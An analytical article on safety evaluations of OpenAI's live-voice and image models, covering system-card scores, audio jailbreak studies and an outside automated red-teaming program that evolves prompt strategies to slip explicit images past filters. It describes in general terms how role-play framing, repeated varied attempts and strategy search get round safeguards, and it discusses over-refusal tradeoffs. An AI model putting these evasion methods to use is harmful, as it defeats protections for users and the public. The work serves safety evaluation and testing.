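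OpenAI does not specify whether GPT-Live's live checks work on sound, text or both. Its red teamers tested problems that a transcript would not show, including child-like voices and distorted audio. OpenAI concluded from two follow-up rounds that its fixes were robust, but it published no scores for these problems.

### Two sets of difficult prompts

OpenAI did publish scores for two other tests, which compared GPT-Live with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. The scores appear to be the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI used that measure in similar tests of GPT-5, where language models graded the responses.

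The first test used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice chats to improve OpenAI's models. The company checked their permissions, took steps to remove personal information, and built each category around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally. It then transcribed the audio, generated a response from the model and graded the response. The description doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript, but OpenAI calls its new tests "audio-native" in the launch announcement, which suggests the recording.

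For the second test, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies and related guidance, then turned them into synthetic speech. This let it test rare situations and borderline requests. It focused on areas where it thought its existing models were weakest.

In the table, each cell has the older model's score first and GPT-Live's second.

| Category | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Real prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, mini |
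|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
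| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The clearest improvement is in illicit behaviour. On the real prompts, the larger model's rate of unsafe responses fell from 26% to 3%, and the change was similar on the synthetic test. Responses about self-harm also improved in both tests and for both sizes of model.

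Results were mixed for emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-Live-1 scored higher than its predecessor on synthetic prompts (0.91, up from 0.72) but lower on real ones (0.82, down from 0.88). OpenAI notes that the fall is not statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but a fall of that size would normally be significant with about 270 or more, so there were probably fewer. A test this small could easily miss a real decline. The safest reading is that the results don't show whether GPT-Live-1 is better or worse than its predecessor with real users who rely on it emotionally.

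The pattern is similar but weaker for mental health. The larger model's score rose from 0.57 to 0.84 on synthetic prompts and stayed at 0.90 on real ones.

### Why real conversations are different

OpenAI explains that its synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks. Real conversations are often ambiguous and have longer histories, and some users keep trying to steer the model towards an unsafe answer. OpenAI says failures in these conversations can be subtler and less severe, but still important.

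Emotional reliance can be harder to detect in real conversations than in synthetic prompts. A synthetic prompt might have a user announce that they are leaving all their friends for ChatGPT, and a model can learn to respond with concern. A real user might chat every evening for a month and mention in passing that nobody else listens. A warm reply would be fine on the first evening but perhaps not on the thirtieth. Because no single sentence breaks a rule, the model needs the conversation history to notice the problem.

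The synthetic prompts may also resemble GPT-Live's training data, because OpenAI generated them from its own policies and presumably trained the model to follow the same policies. A high score therefore indicates that the model learned what OpenAI meant to teach it, but may not reflect how it responds to real users, who don't phrase their problems in the language of a policy document.

These scores don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The score of 0.82 on real prompts about emotional reliance means that 18% of responses failed. If one conversation in 1,000 were as difficult as those prompts, that failure rate would produce about 18 unsafe responses per 100,000 conversations, plus any failures in the easier ones. If one in 50 were that difficult, it would produce about 360. OpenAI has not published the actual share, and without it nobody can convert the score into a number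 of affected people.

The prompts on sexual content and personal data in the real set were not very hard for Advanced Voice Mode, which scored 0.96 on both, even though OpenAI had built that set around the model's poor responses. Some of those responses may have been less than ideal without breaking a policy. Or the older model may have improved by the time OpenAI tested the latest version.

A more serious gap is that neither test's results cover over-refusal. An assistant that ended every conversation immediately would score 1.00 in every row. GPT-Live probably doesn't do this, since OpenAI's human testers strongly preferred it in conversations of five to ten minutes, but a preference test could miss a model that refuses too many questions about medicine or sex. OpenAI also presents the scores as results for the models, so they probably measure trained behaviour and provide little evidence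 about the live checks.

OpenAI kept the older voice modes available after the launch because GPT-Live lacked video and screen sharing. Anyone who chose Advanced Voice Mode to show ChatGPT something through the camera was therefore still talking to the model with the lower scores.

OpenAI responded to the uncertainty about emotional reliance by announcing longer-term measurement and monitoring after launch. This is sensible because dependence develops over weeks, so tests of individual responses can hardly detect it. Useful results would include how many users show signs of dependence and whether GPT-Live changes that number.

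### New versions and other companies' voice apps

By August, soon after the July tests, people could use ChatGPT Voice in the desktop app to control their computer and coordinate software agents, according to Uberti and Malkani. A misheard instruction, or one from a television in the background, could then trigger unwanted actions, not just a bad answer. OpenAI had promised to reassess its safeguards before this kind of change.

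GPT-Live-1.1 followed in the autumn. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that OpenAI opened this version to outside developers on 19 November. Like its predecessor, it can listen and speak at the same time. GPT-Live-1.1 has its own system card, so the July scores should not be applied to it.

Developers who build on OpenAI's voice models have some of the same protections as ChatGPT's users. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that run during Realtime API sessions and can halt a conversation that breaks OpenAI's rules on harmful content. Developers can add their own checks. They must also make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

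GPT-Live-1 became available to developers in September. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), a business using this version, unlike ChatGPT, can choose which larger model handles difficult questions, including one from another company. Answers from another company's model then depend on that company's safety training. OpenAI's July scores covered GPT-Live working with OpenAI's own models, so they may not hold when it works with another company's.

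GPT-Live-1 also supplies transcripts and can mark where turns begin and end, so a business can easily run an ordinary text filter on its calls. The filter would miss anything the transcript leaves out, which may matter little for a restaurant's booking line but more for an app that talks to patients.

Since 31 July, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried SynthID, a watermark that OpenAI's public verification tool can detect. The watermark can help someone work out where a recording came from after the call, but it does not restrict what the model says.

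### An input guard against disguised speech

Outside researchers have published the kind of figures that the July card lacks, though for other models. Feng, Liang and colleagues tested attacks and defences on ten open models that accept speech (*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, 2026). They turned 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into synthetic speech and gave the models only the audio. A language model judged the answers.

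They compared two defences: VoiceShield, a classifier that examines the user's speech before it reaches the model, and a written instruction telling the model to be careful. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded and, in the last row, the share of harmless requests that were refused.

| What the user's audio contained | No defence | Input guard | Written instruction |
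|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| A jailbreak spoken openly | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| The request inside a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| The request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Repeated tries with different speakers, styles or languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Repeated tries with altered sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

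The guard stopped nearly all the openly spoken jailbreaks and more than half of the story-based ones that would otherwise have succeeded. But it made almost no difference when harmless material surrounded the request or when attackers tried repeatedly with different ways of speaking. It also nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests. The written instruction was much more effective against most attacks, but it led the models to refuse almost half of all harmless requests, too many for a general assistant.

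In the results for repeated tries, a request counted as a success if any version of it worked, so 45.8% is the share of requests that eventually got through. An attack can reach that level with a low success rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 46% of the time. A guard that halved the chance to 1.5% would still let through about 26% of requests. Some versions also changed the language, so the sound of the voice alone does not explain the result.

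The comparison still points to a weakness of input checks, which is that an attacker can repeat a request in different accents, moods and languages until the check misses one. OpenAI has two further safeguards against this that Feng and colleagues did not test. GPT-Live's output check examines the answer, and dangerous instructions are much the same whether the person asking was calm or excited. Someone who tries 20 versions of a forbidden question also leaves a pattern in their account, which is presumably why OpenAI's monitors treat repeated attempts at biological misuse more harshly.

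Stories and role-play are harder to counter in that way, because they need only one rewrite and succeeded for more than a third of requests when no defence was in place. Feng and colleagues also describe earlier work in which harmful instructions got past an initial filter when they came in the middle of an innocent conversation. GPT-Live's checks should help because they continue throughout the conversation.

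### The same requests as text and as speech

Speech might also weaken the model's own refusals. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took a known text jailbreak that hides a request inside layers of fiction and had a synthetic voice read it in five styles, including authoritative, urgent and warm. They compared the text version with the most successful spoken style on three collections of harmful requests.

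GPT-4o Realtime, the version of GPT-4o for live speech, was more vulnerable to the attack in speech than in text. The attack succeeded on 40% to 44% of written requests, depending on the collection, and 55% to 67% of spoken ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already weak against text, and the success rate rose from 73% to 86% for written requests to 86% to 89% for spoken ones. But Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, was less vulnerable to speech on all three collections, with success rates 6 to 14 percentage points lower than for text. Yu and colleagues attribute this to instability in how the model processes audio.

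So speech is not always the weaker route. The comparison also gives speech a small advantage, because the researchers tried five spoken styles and compared the best one with a single text version. Wang and colleagues varied the speaker and found that models refused openly harmful words about as often in speech as in text. Both findings can be true if models recognise a blunt request equally well in either form but are more likely to comply with a request framed as a story when a voice performs it.

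Yu and colleagues' most striking figure, a 98.3% success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from a different attack that rewrote its spoken prompts over 30 rounds. With an ordinary voice, that attack already succeeded 89.6% of the time. The expressive delivery therefore added less than nine points, and most of the success came from the repeated rewriting.

Both commercial models in the study are now old. OpenAI launched GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, had released version 2.1 by September, and now also offers developers GPT-Live. Google has released several newer Gemini models, including the Gemini 3 Pro that Wang and colleagues tested. The study's percentages should not be applied to these newer models. But Yu and colleagues needed only ordinary developer access for their tests, and since September other researchers have been able to run the same comparison on GPT-Live-1.

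## ChatGPT's image filters in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI has published far more detail about its image filters than about its checks on live speech. Images are also easier to test because OpenAI can run the same image through each check separately. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which came out in April, gives counts for each check, so readers can calculate how much each one adds.

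### From request to finished picture

Images 2.0 already had the two input checks and the output check used in the later version. The same "safety reasoning model" does the second input check and the output check, so if it misclassifies a kind of content in the input, it may also miss that content in the output.

OpenAI kept this arrangement for Images 2.5 in September and added a joint analysis of the prompt and the uploaded picture. The joint analysis is meant to catch cases like the neighbour's, in which a harmless photograph and a harmless request together make a man look like a drunk driver. The safety model in Images 2.0 already received both the text and the pictures, but OpenAI said only that it checked whether any input broke a rule.

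By April, OpenAI had also changed what its evaluations count as a failure. It now tries to judge whether a picture would do real harm, whereas it used to match pictures against a list of forbidden categories. A drawing of a wound in a first-aid leaflet might match "gore" on a list but is unlikely to hurt anyone. For the higher-risk categories involving minors, OpenAI runs several evaluations in parallel.

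### What each check caught

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. The model generated 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each one ten times, and by consensus it marked 685 (22.0%) as violations. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 the prompt check and the image check would each have stopped on its own.

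The card gives the totals and the number that only the prompt check caught. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image check had a recall of 87.3% and the prompt check 77.2%. Together they caught 658 of the 685 pictures, a recall of 96.1%. Adding the prompt check to the image check cut the number of misses from 87 to 27.

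A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, their miss rates of 12.7% and 22.8% would multiply, and both would miss 2.9% of the pictures, or about 20 of the 685. Both actually missed 27, so their mistakes are somewhat related. The prompt check caught 77% of all the violations but only 69% of those that the image check had missed.

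This overlap is small, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in 20. If the prompt check had also missed everything the image check missed, 87 pictures would have got through, so the two checks are much closer to being independent than to duplicating each other. A little overlap is also unsurprising, because some content, such as an obscure extremist symbol, is probably hard to recognise both in a written request and in a picture.

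OpenAI's summary figure is 99.1%, the share of hostile prompts that led to a safe result. This makes the filters look better than they are, because 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures (78%) did not violate the policy and would have counted as safe without any filters. The recall of 96.1% is the better measure of what the filters do.

Both figures also depend on the grader's accuracy. If it had wrongly passed 1% of the 2,427 pictures it rated acceptable, the test would have contained another 24 violations. The filters might have caught most of those. But OpenAI's grader and its safety model are both automated systems that apply the company's policies, so they may well miss some of the same violations, and the test would count those pictures as safe.

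### Why thinking mode has lower recall

Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, which can reason about a request, search the web and produce several pictures from one prompt. On the same hostile prompts, the filters seem to do much worse in this mode:

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
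| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations that got through | 27 | 58 |
| Those violations as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced more pictures because OpenAI ran the prompts additional times. The first run had yielded too few violations to measure recall well.

The share of unsafe results is the share of pictures that violate the policy multiplied by the share of violations that the filters miss. That is 22.0% times 3.9% in ordinary mode and 6.7% times 12.5% in thinking mode, both a little under 0.9%. The filters miss a larger share of violations in thinking mode, but fewer pictures violate the policy because OpenAI trained this mode to turn a hostile request into a harmless picture.

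That training probably explains the lower recall too, because it removes pictures that the filters would easily catch. Suppose a model draws 100 forbidden pictures, 90 blatant and ten subtle, and the filters catch all of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones. Their recall is 95%. If OpenAI then trains the model to avoid 80 of the blatant pictures, the filters catch the other ten and the same five subtle ones. Their recall falls to 15 out of 20, or 75%, although the filters are no worse and the same five pictures get through.

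A second possible cause is that the prompt is a poorer guide to the picture in thinking mode, because the model adds its own reasoning and whatever it finds online to the user's words. This would help explain why the prompt check lost far more recall than the image check did. OpenAI doesn't discuss this possibility, and its figures can't separate it from the first explanation.

Recall is a poor way to compare two models that behave differently, because a company could raise its filters' recall by making its image model behave worse.

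### Images 2.5 on a harder test

Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. For the September card, OpenAI tested both on hostile prompts and retested Images 2.0 for comparison. Users would have seen an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt, using a test that counts only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. None of the differences in unsafe pictures was statistically significant, overall or in any category. The results are consistent with a modest improvement or no improvement.

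The 1.64% for Images 2.0 is nearly double the 0.87% in its April card. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but the prompts, the grading or the settings must have been different. Images 2.0 and Sunburst can therefore be compared fairly only by using the figures in the September card. Comparing April's 0.87% with Sunburst's 1.09% would wrongly suggest that the newer model was less safe.

| Category | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Unsafe picture shown: Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
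|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
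| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Some of these percentages rest on very few pictures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the extremism figures fit a set of 39, with one unsafe picture for Images 2.0 and none for the newer models. The sexual category fits a set of 193, with one unsafe picture for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. The fall from four to one is large as a percentage but could be due to chance. If the two models differed on only three prompts, all three differences would favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance alone.

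The categories differ much more clearly in how much safety depends on the filters. When a prompt asked for something sexual, Sunburst produced a safe picture only about one time in ten, and the filters stopped nearly all the rest. With political prompts, nine in ten pictures were safe before any filter acted. If the filters failed, sexual pictures would be by far the biggest problem.

The filters were weakest in the wrongdoing category. Assuming every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, Sunburst's filters stopped about 78% of violations in this category, compared with about 99% in the sexual category. It was also the only category where both new models let through more than Images 2.0, though the increase was not significant.

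This is likely because nudity is visible in the picture, whereas wrongdoing often depends on how someone plans to use the picture. An image of a restaurant receipt could be a prop for a school play or part of a false expense claim.

The new joint analysis of prompts and uploaded pictures should have helped most with malicious edits. OpenAI puts requests that include an image under "Other", along with satire of religious figures, compromising pictures of real people and jailbreaks. Sunburst's rate in that category was 1.64%, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0, and the difference was again not significant. Unlike April's card, this one has no separate figures for each check, so the benefit of the new analysis is still unproven.

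OpenAI found some statistically significant changes elsewhere. Both new models more often answered hostile prompts with safe pictures, and the filters had less to block. The share of safe pictures rose from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare. OpenAI made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few of the significant results in individual categories could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is the same for both models.

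### What an extra check costs

Every additional filter also has false alarms. Take filters that each catch 80% of violations and wrongly block 5% of permitted requests, and suppose that their errors are unrelated:

| Number of filters | Violations caught | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 14.3% |

The second filter adds 16 points of recall, but the third adds only about three, because few violations remain for it to catch. Each added filter increases false alarms by nearly the same amount.

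OpenAI measured this drawback when it first built image generation into GPT-4o, a launch described in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Its earlier image generator, DALL·E, was a separate model. The new generator was part of the model that talked to the user, so that model could decline a request in conversation before it reached the filters. OpenAI scored the system on prompts from outside red teamers, first without these chat refusals and then with them.

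| | Without chat refusals | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe pictures | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Avoids over-refusal | 0.941 | 0.856 |

The chat refusals cut unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%. They also more than doubled over-refusal, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people ask for forbidden pictures. If the scores applied to ordinary use and one request in 100 were hostile, then among 10,000 requests the chat refusals would prevent one or two unsafe pictures and block about 840 permitted requests. The real number of wrongful refusals is surely much lower, because red teamers tend to write requests close to the limits of the policy, while most people ask for ordinary things such as a birthday card or a logo. But even at a tenth of that rate, OpenAI would refuse more than 80 permitted requests to stop one or two unsafe pictures.

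That could still be worthwhile if the bad pictures were sexual images of a real person, since a wrongly refused user can usually reword the request. It is harder to justify for a mildly offensive cartoon, and an average over all categories doesn't show this difference.

OpenAI was trying to refuse less at the time. In the week of the launch, OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects towards preventing real-world harm. Sam Altman called the launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom." The chat refusals worked against that aim, at least in the red teamers' tests.

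The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no over-refusal scores. All of their test prompts were hostile, so the results don't measure how often the filters block innocent requests. OpenAI may have reduced these mistaken refusals since 2025. Its newer safety model reasons about the policy, which should help with borderline requests, and the image models increasingly draw a safe picture instead of triggering a block, which is a good sign. But a stricter filter would also have improved most of the published scores, so readers can't tell whether the filters have become more accurate or just stricter.

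### Dangerous information in a picture

Images 2.0 can draw dense, legible text, so it can make an infographic that works as instructions. A filter designed to detect blood or nudity would not flag a diagram of a laboratory procedure.

OpenAI tried to get the model to produce infographics that could help a beginner make dangerous substances such as biological toxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. In a few cases the expert found the content accurate enough that it might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the safety model now applies this policy to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs.

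On 772 test images, the safety model's recall and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's filters for biological risks in text. OpenAI doesn't give either figure.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI measured the risk differently, by having the image model draw its answers to questions OpenAI uses to assess language models' knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The model showed its working in the picture, but OpenAI graded only the final answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "High" threshold in either subject, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

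Cybersecurity was newly included. In April, OpenAI had dismissed that risk, saying that an image model cannot create and run code. The image model still cannot do this, but a person can copy text out of a picture, and OpenAI's newer test accounts for this better.

### A hundred tries

The 0.87% failure rate applies to a single attempt, and a determined user can try again. If every attempt at an unsafe picture had an independent 0.87% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% at the 80th attempt and reach about 58% by the 100th (1 − 0.9913^100).

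Real attempts are not independent. The 0.87% is an average over many prompts, and some of them probably work almost every time while most never do. In an extreme case, 27 of OpenAI's 3,112 prompts would always succeed and the others would always fail. Someone who repeated one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would then still have only a 0.87% chance of getting an unsafe picture. Trying 100 different prompts would raise the chance to about 58%, but the picture might be unrelated to the one they wanted.

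But people learn from failed attempts, which raises their odds of success. A user can replace a word that triggers a refusal, or further edit a picture that is only partly what they wanted. This kind of persistence made a large difference in Feng and colleagues' tests of spoken requests. OpenAI's tests don't measure it because they use a fixed set of hostile prompts.

OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once in thinking mode, so it could have reported how often a prompt that failed at first succeeded later, but it published only the combined totals.

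Repeated attempts are also getting quicker. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from 4 November, announces a version that generates pictures 50% faster. Through the API, Flare can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, so 100 attempts could take ten minutes. The filters judge each attempt separately, so account monitoring has to detect the series.

A small failure rate also matters more because OpenAI's users now create 4 billion images a week. If one in 10,000 of those came from a prompt as hostile as the test prompts, and the filters let through 1% of the results, users would receive about 4,000 unsafe images a week. OpenAI has not published the share of hostile prompts, so the real number could be much smaller or larger.

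OpenAI relies partly on tracing the pictures that get past its filters. It attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of where a file came from, and Images 2.0 added an invisible watermark. With Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for pictures from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API. A screenshot normally loses the metadata, so a watermark in the picture is a useful backup. Both can help a victim show that a picture is fake, but neither prevents anyone from making or sharing it.

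Images 2.6 can also make GIFs. This creates a new problem for the output check, because each frame of a short animation might be acceptable while the movement is sexual or violent. OpenAI has published a separate system card for Images 2.6, covering its capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance tools. The September scores are for still pictures from the older models, so they don't show how well the filters detect sexual or violent movement.

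## Image safeguards tested by outsiders

OpenAI tested its image filters on a fixed set of hostile prompts, but a determined user will keep changing the prompt. Several outside groups have tried to reproduce that behaviour. The most careful test comes from White Circle, a company that sells safety products for AI systems. In September 2026 its researchers published results from a program that attacks commercial image models, identifies which attempts came closest to producing a forbidden picture and tries again, with people checking the pictures afterwards.

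### A program that improves its own attacks

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built around a language model that no longer refuses requests. The program starts with a definition of the forbidden content and three to five one-sentence scenes. It uses these to write strategies, which are general instructions for phrasing a request, and then writes many prompts from each strategy. The image model gets three attempts at each prompt. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the pictures, and the program keeps and varies the strategies that score best. After 2,500 attempts, it freezes the top five strategies and uses them for another 1,500.

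The program's success rate against the researchers' own test system was 3.7% when it worked on strategies, but only 0.9% when it improved individual prompts instead. A company that blocks prompts one at a time is therefore still vulnerable, because the program can use the same strategy to write another. The program also relies on the researchers' general advice on getting round filters, without which its success rate was only 0.3%.

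The main test was on female nudity, which all the tested services prohibit and people can judge fairly consistently. A prompt succeeded if human reviewers confirmed that at least one of its three pictures was explicit. Borderline pictures did not count.

| Image model | Success during the search | Success with the five best strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.7% | 9.5% |
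| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | not tested |

GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, did about four times better than DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. The exact ratio is uncertain because 3.3% represents at most 16 successes. At three attempts per prompt, the 1,500 attempts cover at most 500 prompts.

Each prompt was also tried three times, so GPT-Image-2's rate per attempt was between 1.1%, if each successful prompt produced only one explicit picture, and 3.3%, if all three pictures were explicit.

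The researchers used the developer interface with its default moderation setting. In ChatGPT, a language model may refuse a request before it reaches the image model, so the app could be harder to attack.

White Circle has a commercial interest in finding flaws in safeguards, and its own staff decided which pictures counted as explicit, but they seem to have been strict. Gemini's scores alone would have given a success rate of 24.4% for DALL·E 3, and the human check lowered that to 13.3%. The true rate may be a little higher, because the reviewers checked only pictures Gemini had flagged, and in a separate comparison Gemini missed about 30% of the explicit pictures from DALL·E 3. White Circle is withholding its successful prompts and the unsafe pictures, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

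### Violence, hate and self-harm

The program did better in most other categories. Gemini flagged too many of these pictures for the researchers to review them all, so they labelled a sample and multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's flags by the share of sampled flags that were correct. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini counted 54.9% of prompts as successes, but only 38% of the flagged pictures in the sample were real violations, which gives an estimate of 20.9%.

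| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

These estimates are rougher than the nudity results. The correction uses the share of pictures that Gemini flagged correctly, but the success rate is a share of prompts. A prompt with two or three flagged pictures has a better chance of including a real violation, so the correction may lower the rate too much. Some cells also rest on 60 pictures labelled by one person. The 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3 is the exception, because people checked every success.

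The reviewers also agreed less about hate than about nudity. Their agreement was 0.24 for hate and 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rest of a scene can determine whether a red liquid is blood or paint.

The result for hate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own test, in which only 0.36% of hostile prompts about hate produced an unsafe picture from Images 2.0. A better attacker could explain part of the gap, but the two groups probably also disagree about which pictures are hateful. The nudity figures are safer to rely on, because White Circle is withholding its definitions for hate and suicide to prevent misuse and readers cannot compare them with OpenAI's policy.

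### Why earlier attacks looked more successful

Success rates of 3.3% and 13.3% are lower than those in earlier research, which reported 85.7% on DALL·E 3 for an attack called FGPI and 31.3% for another called RPG-RT. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran these two attacks and an older one as well as they could, and first scored the resulting images with the kind of automatic judge that earlier researchers had used. They then rescored the same images with Gemini, which they had given strict definitions and checked against human labels.

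| Attack | Target | Success by the original kind of judge | Success after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | Test system with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style attack | Test system with a lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 attempts (0.3%) |

The last row exaggerates the fall because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts attempts. If the three real violations came from three different prompts, the comparable figure would be 3 of 33, or 9%, which is still far below 52%.

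The automatic judges made two kinds of mistake. On a sample of 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, human reviewers had marked 53 as explicit. The published precision and recall imply roughly these counts:

| Judge | Explicit pictures caught (of 53) | Other pictures wrongly flagged (of 136) |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 4 | 2 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 6 | 18 |
| InternVL2 | 42 | 78 |
| Gemini with White Circle's definitions | 37 | 18 |

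NudeNet missed nearly all of the explicit pictures, while InternVL2 caught most of them but also flagged more than half of the others. A researcher measuring a filter would therefore think it was excellent using NudeNet and terrible using InternVL2.

An attack trained against a judge makes these errors worse. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless picture in 50, always because of a skin-coloured fabric. This hardly matters on a random sample, but a program rewarded for each flag will learn to put the fabric in every picture. Its measured success rate will then approach 100% without a single violation. This is probably how the first attack in the table went from 100% to zero. Wan and colleagues found that automatic judges also disagree about text jailbreaks, but the replies they compared did not come from an attacker trained against those judges.

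Three other attacks, including the well-known SneakyPrompt, worked on 92% to 100% of prompts when White Circle repeated them against the open models their inventors had used. Against DALL·E 3, all three failed on every prompt, according to both the attacks' own judges and human reviewers. The commercial safeguards were much harder to beat, and bad judging does not explain the difference.

Stricter settings helped too. With Gemini as its judge, the curiosity-driven attack succeeded 13.0% of the time against a test system with a lenient filter, and never succeeded after the researchers made the filter stricter. White Circle's program still got through the strict filter about 5% of the time. Strict filters usually block some harmless pictures, but the experiment did not measure how many.

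Another weakness of RPG-RT was that it mostly recombined pieces of prompts that people had written. When the researchers gave it simpler starting prompts, it had no real successes. A company can block a published collection of prompts fairly easily, so an attack that depends on one will look much weaker a year later.

Better judges have safeguards of their own, which interfered with testing those of other systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed to score 261 of 582 sexual pictures, and GPT-4.1 refused 242.

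### Higher rates on newer models

White Circle later tested newer image models and reported success rates of 7.8% on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 20.7% on Nano Banana 2.1, both more than double the rates for the previous versions. OpenAI, however, found no significant change in unsafe pictures between Images 2.0 and Flare, and measured a lower rate for Flare in the sexual category.

Both results can be correct because a fixed set of prompts and an adaptive attacker test different things. Suppose an old model fails on 20 of 1,000 test prompts, and the company fixes half of those failures, so the new model fails on ten. But the new model is also better at following indirect descriptions, which makes it vulnerable to a kind of request that none of the 1,000 prompts uses. The score on the fixed test improves, but an adaptive attacker finds the new weakness and uses it for the rest of its attempts,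 so its success rate goes up.

OpenAI acknowledges that Images 2.5 is more realistic and could make more convincing sexual deepfakes if it had no safeguards. A more capable model could plausibly give an attacker more abilities to exploit, but neither company has shown that this caused the higher rate.

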